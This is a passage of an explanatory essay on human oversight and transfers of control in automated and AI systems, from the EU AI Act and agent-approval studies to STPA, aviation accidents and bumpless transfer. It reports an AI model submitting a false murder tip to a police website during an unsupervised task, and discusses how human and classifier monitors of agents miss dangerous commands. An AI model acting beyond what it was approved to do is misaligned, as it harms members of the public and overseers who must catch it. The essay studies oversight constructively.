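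| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An operator with worse information than the machine has little reason to do so |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Other drivers may hit a car that stops in a fast lane |

The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Its rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

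None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It cited late technical standards and national authorities' delays in setting up the bodies that check compliance. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

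### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone. Europe's data protection law, for instance, limits significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Others stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The strictest require meaningful review, as Washington State does when its agencies use face recognition for high-impact decisions.

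Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. Requiring human checks may then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that flags many honest claimants as frauds. If the program acted alone, the office would probably have to fix it or give it up. With a human check, the office can buy the program and say that a caseworker makes every final decision. If the caseworkers follow nearly all the flags, the claimants gain little protection, and the caseworkers get the blame.

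Green would let government agencies use algorithms under human oversight, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

The proposal sensibly places the burden of proof, since governments often defend algorithms as "evidence-based" while offering no evidence that the human check works. But Green surveyed policy texts, which can't show how often the promise of oversight has led an agency to buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Public review can also fail, as when tribal leaders found the US Census Bureau's consultations too technical to be meaningful.

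### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A human check would be easy to defend if the two together did better than either alone.

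Whether people and AI did better together depended on which of them was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People who were good at a task seemed to know when to ignore the AI, while people who were worse at it than the AI sometimes overruled its correct answers.

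These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks, so the hotel-review result is probably a better guide to the present than the bird result. In the later trial with written medical cases, GPT-4 alone also did better than doctors who could consult it.

### The case for keeping the check

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard, whose main purpose may be to prevent the worst mistakes. A program might get 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, one of them fatally. Suppose a reviewer caught the fatal mistake but wrongly reversed 30 trivial decisions. Accuracy would fall from 98% to about 95%, but the reviewer would still be worth having.

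People may also have information that the system lacks. The nurse who wondered about 38½ tablets had the only independent evidence that the dose was wrong. A claimant can tell a caseworker about a bereavement or a lost letter when the form has no field for it. Green accepts that treating individuals justly can require human judgment about their circumstances.

AI safety experts also continue to recommend oversight. A report from an international meeting in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt a system.

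These arguments support human sign-off when the reviewer has time, independent information and the authority to refuse, but not when the reviewer has none of these. They also work best for decisions that arrive one at a time, and much of the work no longer arrives that way.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that carries out many steps on its own, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Its supervisor may have to oversee hundreds of small actions, most of them harmless.

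Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and its default settings originally required users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how this changed with experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

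Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and in another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set longer tasks. If each turn contains more actions, they could interrupt more turns while checking a smaller share of the agent's actions.

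People also supervised agents less on more complex tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person took some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% of actions on the most complex. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them.

By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking people to approve each action was not a good safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to work on code, and once in each session it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automatic AI classifier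 that checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also got worse over time, like the people watching Mackworth's clock. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding a person to the automatic check would have achieved little, because the testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. If the testers could have overruled the check, the result might have been far worse. The value of a human reviewer therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer can only add refusals or can also overrule the machine's refusals.

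Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers can leave it running. Its testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. It also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Some rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people do exercise judgment when they are asked only occasionally and about what they want.

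The automatic check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans that month. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is much like a takeover in a car, because the user gets control back when the agent is behaving most questionably, and after going a long time without reviewing its commands.

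### How much checking does a task deserve?

Nobody can check everything an agent does without losing the benefit of using it, so people have to judge which work needs a closer look. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about this. The users checked more when a task was important, and less when they were in a hurry, uninterested or confident in the AI. One described becoming "mindless" once the system had proved it did a good job.

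Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that an automated test caught in two, and contained a mistake that the test missed in the other two. The participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows that few of them had simply accepted the agent's work.

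| What participants did about a hidden mistake | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest loss occurred when people checked the agent's work, but not in a way that would reveal the mistake. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the bill should come to zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider how the program might fail. Skilled programmers found more of the mistakes, but people with more experience of using AI agents did not.

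A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 mistakes were seen by only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The tasks were short, the mistakes were artificial and nothing depended on the result. One participant gave the low stakes as a reason not to try harder. The share of mistakes that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to programming in general. The gap between confidence and success is more troubling, because people who feel sure they have checked enough have no reason to keep checking.

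### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to a user who must both get a task done and guard against the agent's mistakes. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. The user tires of approving them and takes shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Over months, the user also does less of the underlying work and loses the skill to judge it.

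AI systems add a danger that Bainbridge's factory computers didn't pose, because developers often train them on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident, simplified accounts. The next version then gets even less scrutiny, and its developers may mistake the higher approval rate for progress.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They accept that better tools would help, but answer the claim that better explanations will solve the problem by pointing out that explanations can be wrong and that a tired person may not read them. Others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, and Mitchell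 and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems.

The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a session, which fits the claim about fatigue. The claim about lost skill has weaker support because the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear lasting decline after doctors stopped using AI. Supervisors can also improve, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where the share of hidden mistakes that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results halfway through. Practice at the tasks may explain part of that gain, and most people who supervise agents never learn which mistakes they missed. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it directly.

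### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

Human approval can only prevent actions that somebody sees. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Nobody approved the tip itself, although a person had approved the exercise as a whole.

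The tip went undetected at Anthropic for about two months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

The tip probably did little damage because the site had marked it as spam, a safeguard Anthropic didn't control. In a report that October, Anthropic described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

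A stop button like the one Article 14 describes would not have helped here, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Someone needed to be responsible for reading the records of the model's actions soon enough to warn the police. Alternatively, the model could have practised on copies of web pages, where a false tip would have reached no one.

### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

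A human formally made the decision to strike, but what that person relied on is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly using Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision in such cases and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

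Some of these accounts could be true together. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old record that describes a school as something else. If the officer checked the target against the same record, the check would have confirmed the error, much as the bar-code scan confirmed the overdose of Septra. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether this happened, or whether AI had any part in choosing the school.

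The pace is also hard to interpret. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have studied some targets for months. To judge whether the approval amounted to meaningful human control, investigators would need to know how long the officer had to decide, what evidence the officer saw, who had given the warnings and whether they reached the officer.

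### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Writers on AI safety distinguish between handing trust to an AI system and handing it decisions. People hand over trust when the system could seriously harm them and they could not prevent it, so they have to rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the system's choices take effect in practice, even if a person formally approves them.

People can hand over trust and decisions separately. A programmer may decide everything an application does and have an agent write the code. The programmer is still trusting the agent if it could hide a security flaw that the programmer would never find. In the Swedish breast screening trial, clinics let the AI decide which mammograms got a second reader, but limited the trust this required by having a radiologist look at every image.

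Laws that require human approval are mainly meant to keep decisions with people. They give little reason to trust a system if the person approving its actions can't recognise a harmful one. Making a system trustworthy also doesn't settle who should decide. An honest financial adviser who follows every instruction may still be more willing to take risks than the client, and a client who signs whatever the adviser suggests will end up taking as much risk as the adviser prefers.

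Some of these writers expect powerful organisations such as companies to give AI systems wide access to their computers before they have good reason to rely on the systems. They expect the same organisations to later keep people approving decisions for too long, after the systems can make them better and faster. People who think human judgment should count for its own sake would reject the second half of this forecast.

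The distinction is also a matter of degree. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, but few people would say its owners have given up control. The owners rely on audits, laws and the likelihood that some employees would refuse to take part. AI systems can also check one another, but copies of one model may share a fault, in which case a thousand copies offer less protection than a thousand employees. Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

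## How designers plan and manage transfers of control

Designers of automated systems can decide before a transfer of control who will take over, what that person will need to know and how much time they will have. Similarly, a company's auditors know what to check and whom to tell because someone decided this before anything went wrong.

### Responsibility modelling

A design team can start by listing the duties involved and looking for any that nobody holds. In 1994, Dobson and Strens proposed using models of responsibility to plan computer systems, and Sommerville, Lock and Storer describe a simple version in *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems* (2012). They define a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state while respecting the norms of the organisation and society. Their model shows each responsibility, the agent who holds it, and the resources the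 agent needs, such as ambulances or maps. An agent can be a person, an organisation or software, although Porter and colleagues would say software can have only tasks, not duties.

Sommerville and colleagues modelled the evacuation of a flooded area, using a 2005 emergency in north-west England.

| Responsibility | Holder |
|---|---|
| Assess the risk and order an evacuation | The emergency services' joint command centre |
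| Coordinate the evacuation and keep the area secure | Police |
| Search and rescue | Fire service |
| Arrange transport | District council |
| Set up reception centres | County council |
| Collect information about the evacuees | Nobody |

The emergency plan had left out the last holder, and the researchers noticed only when they drew the model.

The team then interviews the holders about what information they need, where it comes from, how it reaches them and what they record. It also asks what would happen if the information were missing, wrong, incomplete, late or early. In the flood plan, rescuers needed the district council's list of schools, care homes and other places whose occupants couldn't leave unaided. The council might not be able to supply the list outside working hours, so Sommerville and colleagues wanted the emergency system to keep its own copy, even if that copy might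 be out of date.

These interviews take time, but they can reveal that two people understand the same duty differently. One may think arranging a seminar means finding a speaker, while another assumes it includes booking the room. Sommerville and colleagues report that the method works on 300-page emergency plans. They don't claim that it produces better requirements, because nobody can judge the requirements until the system is in use. Listing a name beside every duty also doesn't show that each person has time to carry out theirs.

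### STPA

The next step is to look for ways people and machines could do harm even while carrying out their duties. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this purpose and described it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives detailed instructions.

Older methods mostly look for parts that might fail, but an accident can happen when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The cars moved this way on a ferry, and nobody could drive them ashore.

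An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would cause a loss in the worst conditions. The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines can command which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, it considers four ways to cause a hazard: not giving the command, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, it works out what could cause each of these.

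### An infusion pump alarm, step by step

The infusion pump shows how this works. The entries here are illustrations, not findings from a hospital.

Suppose the loss is serious harm to a patient. The hazards are that the patient gets too little or too much of a drug, or that fluid leaks into the patient's arm. In the control structure, managers set staffing levels and alarm settings, the nurse commands the pump, and the pump drives the fluid. The nurse gets feedback from alarms and displays, and the managers get it from incident reports. The alarm is feedback rather than a command because the pump has no authority over the nurse.

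After an alarm, the nurse can silence it and can restart the infusion.

| Type of unsafe action | Restarting the infusion | Silencing the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | A vital drug stays off | An alarm already dealt with drowns out another patient's |
| Done | The pump pushes fluid into a swollen arm | The nurse is called away and forgets that the fault remains |
| Wrong time or order | The nurse clears a blockage before releasing the pressure behind it, which sends a burst of the drug into the vein | The nurse silences the alarm before reading what it says |
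| Wrong duration | Doesn't apply, because restarting is a single act | The alarm stays off for longer than the patient can go without the drug |

Next, the team looks for causes. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes by where in the control loop the problem arises. If a vital drug stops reaching the patient, the team might find the following causes.

| Where the problem arises | What could happen | Possible remedy |
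|---|---|---|
| The nurse's decision | The nurse takes the alarm for a minor blockage in a routine drip | The alarm names the drug and how long the patient can safely go without it |
| The feedback | The battery dies and no alarm sounds | A separate monitor raises the alarm when it loses contact with the pump |
| The path of the command | The nurse presses "start", but the pump is waiting for another confirmation | The alarm returns unless the pump starts |
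| The process itself | The pump runs, but fluid leaks into the arm | The nurse checks the arm at every restart |

The last remedy restores the check that drop counting used to include without anyone having listed it.

The team can then apply the same questions to the managers, whose commands include how many pumps to assign to each nurse. Suppose a nurse has ten pumps, each sounds once an hour at random, and each alarm takes 2.1 minutes to deal with, the average on the two Chinese wards. While the nurse deals with one alarm, the other nine pumps produce an average of

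9 × 2.1 / 60 ≈ 0.32 alarms

The chance of at least one more alarm is therefore 1 − e^(−0.32), or about 27%. A rule that nurses must answer every alarm immediately would fail about a quarter of the time, however careful they were.

The hospital could send unanswered alarms to a second nurse. But Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process, each may assume that the other is acting. The hospital should therefore specify when the duty passes to the second nurse and show on the first nurse's screen that it has passed. If both nurses are busy, the hospital needs more staff. Managers can use STPA to identify this need, but they still have to find the money to meet it.

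Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods did, found others as well, and cost less. They developed and teach the method, so their summary is weaker evidence than independent trials would be. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. Because STPA is based on the worst case rather than the most likely one, a team with 50 scenarios needs other evidence to decide which to address first.

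### Interdependence analysis

A control structure shows who commands whom, but people and machines can also help each other with the same task. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to plan for this help, mainly in work with robots. IHMC (2017), the institute where several of them worked, distinguishes help that a task requires from optional help that could improve how it is done.

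The analyst divides a job into tasks and lists the abilities each task requires. For each ability, they record whether the main performer can manage alone and whether another performer could make the work faster or more reliable. This analysis can show that a person and a machine should both take part in a task that designers using Fitts's list would have assigned to only one of them.

Detecting a leak from a drip can depend on both a pump and a nurse. The pump can measure pressure continuously but may miss a leak, while the nurse can feel a swollen arm but isn't always there. *Coactive Design* turns such dependencies into three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. The nurse should be able to see whether the pressure is rising, know what the pump will do if it keeps rising, and be able to slow the pump without shutting it off.

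IHMC's team used the approach to win a 2013 contest for controlling simulated disaster robots. The result is encouraging, but the team's programming and skill also contributed. The analysis takes a long time for a large job, and somebody has to update it when the software improves. It is also based on what a typical person can do, which may overstate what a tired person can do.

### Setting a time budget

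Once a team knows which transfers to expect, it has to check that people will have enough time for them. A time budget compares the time available with the time people need, including those who take longer.

Suppose drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most times are short but a few are very long. If the median is m and the standard deviation of the logarithms is s, the share of takeovers that last longer than t is

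P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the average is about 2.8 seconds, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found across 129 studies. For a limit of 10 seconds, the calculation is

(ln 10 − ln 2.5) / 0.5 ≈ 2.77

and about 0.3% of takeovers last longer. The table shows what happens with other limits.

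| Time allowed | Takeovers that last longer, per 10,000 | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds | About 4,100 | 101 metres |
| 5 seconds | About 830 | 181 metres |
| 10 seconds | 28 | 361 metres |
| 16 seconds | 1 | 578 metres |

A design based on the average would fail in four takeovers out of ten. The result also depends heavily on how much drivers vary. If the log standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, about 240 takeovers in 10,000 would last longer than 10 seconds. An experiment with a few dozen drivers can estimate the median fairly well but provides little information about the slowest one in a thousand. The curve also doesn't apply to drivers who are asleep.

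How much warning a driver needs also depends on what counts as taking over. If drivers need 40 seconds to steer steadily, as in Merat and colleagues' study, the car covers 1.4 kilometres in that time, so it would have to learn about the problem from a map or another vehicle. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes having the car simulate its planned route to find situations it can't handle. The car could then warn the driver earlier, explain why, or choose another route to avoid the transfer. The paper describes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

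The earlier a car warns its driver, the further ahead it has to predict trouble and the more often it will be wrong. Drivers who keep taking over unnecessarily may start to ignore the warnings.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers have long had a good solution to one part of the problem, which is to keep the switch itself from disturbing the machine. They call it bumpless transfer. A common type of industrial controller calculates its output from the present error and a stored total of past errors:

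u = K × e + I

Here u is the output, e is the difference between the target and the measurement, K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and I is the stored part.

Suppose an operator is holding a steam valve 60% open by hand. The controller's output is the sum of 5% from the present error and a stored part of 35%, so if the operator switched to automatic control, the valve would drop suddenly to 40%. To prevent this, the controller raises its stored part to 55% before the switch, which brings its output to 60%. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, does this by giving the controller an extra input that tracks the manual setting. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, describes a similar method that keeps the controller in a tracking mode while a person is in charge. When control returns to the person, the manual setting starts from the controller's last output.

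The arithmetic keeps the valve from jumping, but the valve may still be in the wrong position. The engineer Brian Hrankowsky notes in ISA Interchange, a blog of the International Society of Automation, that most people use the term for a version in which the target also changes to match the current measurement. In this version, if a boiler is too hot when control switches, the controller will keep it too hot until somebody changes the target.

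Engineers can't copy a controller's stored state into a person, which is why the drivers in the Stanford experiment oversteered and Bainbridge's operators came in before their shift. A perfectly smooth switch may even be worse, because a jolt would have alerted the person that something was wrong.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, an autopilot's corrections masked a growing problem from the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 until the aircraft was almost out of control. It was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer right engine lost power, which pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot couldn't use it, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left.

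| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | Near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | Returning to centre as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the autopilot kept turning the control wheel while the plane's bank hardly changed. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have felt the need for more and more correction. But he was watching the airspeed fall and didn't look at the wheel, which pilots didn't regularly check. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, he had been out of the control loop for 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

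The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. The crew couldn't believe the readings and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. The forces had torn off parts of the tail, and two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that his over-reliance on the autopilot was a contributing factor. In training, he had been advised to disconnect the autopilot as soon as an engine lost power. But the investigators also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

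### Norman's continuous feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought the trouble was that the autopilot was silent, not that it was flying. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he imagined the captain handing control to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the two would have started looking for the reason.

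Norman supported this with a 1987 incident report. A crew member noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it without knowing what it meant. The remark led the captain to look around the cockpit, where he saw that the autopilot was holding the wheel to one side. The aircraft was losing a large amount of fuel from one wing. Norman also described a 1979 crash in which there was no automation to blame. The captain had become incapacitated during the landing, perhaps from a heart attack, but he hardly ever answered the first officer, so his silence did not alarm the first officer.

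Norman proposed that automation give continuous feedback, including about problems it could still correct. An ordinary alarm sounds only when a reading crosses a limit. On China Airlines 006, an alarm set at the autopilot's limit would have sounded 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Feedback when the control wheel reached 20° would have come 100 seconds before he did so, while the wings were still almost level.

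But feedback takes attention, and people will soon stop noticing a system that comments on every small correction. The autopilot had physically turned the wheel in front of both crews, so the information was available to them. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to present such information well. Language models can now easily produce the kind of remark a first officer would make, but designers still have to decide which remarks are worth interrupting a pilot for.

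### Returning tasks and practising transfers

Designers can also keep people informed by giving them the task back from time to time. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to watch for faults it missed. They noticed few of these over the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group then took over the gauges for ten minutes, as did those in another group who had been monitoring poorly. When the automation resumed, both groups noticed significantly more of the faults it missed.

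Each return of control to a person adds two transfers, either of which can go wrong, and gives up whatever the automation was saving. Timing also matters because the person may be inattentive, and Merat and colleagues' study suggests that it is safer to give such a person engine gauges to watch than a moving car to drive. The method has little to offer if the machine does something no person can, such as making thousands of adjustments a second.

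Returning tasks to people also gives them practice, but routine practice may not prepare them for emergencies. Casner and colleagues' experiment on surprise suggests that training should sometimes include unexpected transfers. This takes simulator time, which the organisation has to keep paying for even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### When nobody responds

Some people won't respond however good the warning is, so the machine needs a safe state that it can reach alone. A car under UN Regulation 157 does this through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Many infusion pumps slow at the end of an infusion to a rate just high enough to keep the vein open.

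A fallback state that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another. An infusion pump can slow to a trickle if it is delivering saline, but not if it is delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and a stopped car is a danger in a fast lane. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of an AI system that manages a city's electricity, where many people could suffer or die if the system shut down because one person told it to. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each situation, and may need a sequence of them, such as slowing down, leaving the lane and then stopping.

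Critch and Krueger list general methods for shutdown and handoff as an open research problem for AI. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people and learning machines work at such different speeds that they don't fit together easily. A programming agent could make many changes before its supervisor has read the first warning. Stopping halfway might also leave the software broken, so the last working version might be a better safe state.

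A safe state often requires backup equipment, such as a second set of brakes, which adds to the machine's cost.

### Recording who had control

After a transfer goes wrong, investigators need to know who had control and when. The NTSB had to infer from the movement of the control wheel when the China Airlines captain disconnected the autopilot. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, and the crew flew on for longer than that after the dive, so their conversation during it was lost.

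A better record would include when the machine signaled for help, who accepted control, and what information each had at the time. Sommerville and colleagues planned a record like this for the flood system, which would store every incoming radio message with its time and sender. Regulation 157 also requires cars to record some of this information.

Such records can protect an operator as well as incriminate one. If the log shows that the alarm came 0.2 seconds before a crash, it is harder to blame the person at the wheel. But a log that records only the name of whoever had control could make that person a moral crumple zone. Detailed records also let managers watch their staff. They can't show what a person understood, and they are useful before an accident only if somebody reads them.

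### Giving authority to whoever has better information

Designers usually decide in advance who will have authority in each situation. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes letting authority move to whichever party currently has the better information. The paper considers a freight site where a central computer directs self-driving vehicles. The computer has data on the whole site, but that data may be out of date, while each vehicle senses its own surroundings.

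A vehicle would gain authority when it neared its destination, when its sensor readings contradicted the central computer's information, or when that information was too old. The computer would regain authority when the vehicle had finished or was stuck. Each transfer would take effect only when the receiver acknowledged it, much as the arriving doctor repeats the main tasks under I-PASS. If neither side had reliable information, the vehicle would stop and request help.

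Markaj and colleagues simulated two vehicles heading for the same loading point, which the computer had wrongly recorded as ready. Under fixed authority, both vehicles relied on this record and blocked each other after 12 seconds. Under the new rule, the first vehicle gained authority after seven seconds and corrected the record. The computer then held the second vehicle back, and both vehicles finished their work.

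This was a single scenario, and Markaj and colleagues set the thresholds by hand. They also moved authority only between pieces of software, which can exchange it almost instantly. A person who suddenly gained authority because a sensor had failed would be in the same position as the Air France 447 crew.

The rule also requires a way to tell whose information is better. A false reading can look as clear as a true one, as it did with MCAS, and some machines have no second sensor to check it against.

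Even perfect information may not justify handing over authority. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who is sure a patient needs an anaesthetic but expects the patient to refuse it. The doctor still has to ask and accept the answer. The patient has authority because it is the patient's body, not because the patient knows more about anaesthetics.

### Conflicting interests and values

Some design methods try to address such questions from the start. In the early 1980s, Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School developed one called ETHICS. A team using it sets goals for efficiency and for job satisfaction, works out technical and organisational options side by side, and chooses a combination that meets both sets of goals.

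LSCITS's *Socio Technical Systems Engineering Handbook*, which summarises almost 20 years of British research, reports that most developers don't use methods of this kind. Companies largely abandoned them in the late 1980s for approaches that promised leaner production. The handbook also reports that some people consider the methods' humanistic values incompatible with managers' values, and that there are no agreed standards for judging whether the methods have succeeded.

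Whether people take on the extra work a system requires can depend on who has more power. Sommerville and colleagues give the example of hospital administrators who want information that only doctors can supply, which would mean extra work for the doctors. If the doctors have enough power, they refuse, and the system has to do without the information. If the administrators have more, the doctors change how they record their patients' care. A responsibility model can show who would do the extra work and who would benefit, but the hospital still has to decide whether that is fair.

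Incentives can also lead a company to ignore a good analysis. A diagram of the 737 MAX's controls would have shown that pilots needed to know about the MCAS flight-control software, but Boeing had a financial reason to leave it out of the manual. An analyst inside the company could have pointed out the omission, but would have needed the authority to make Boeing correct it.
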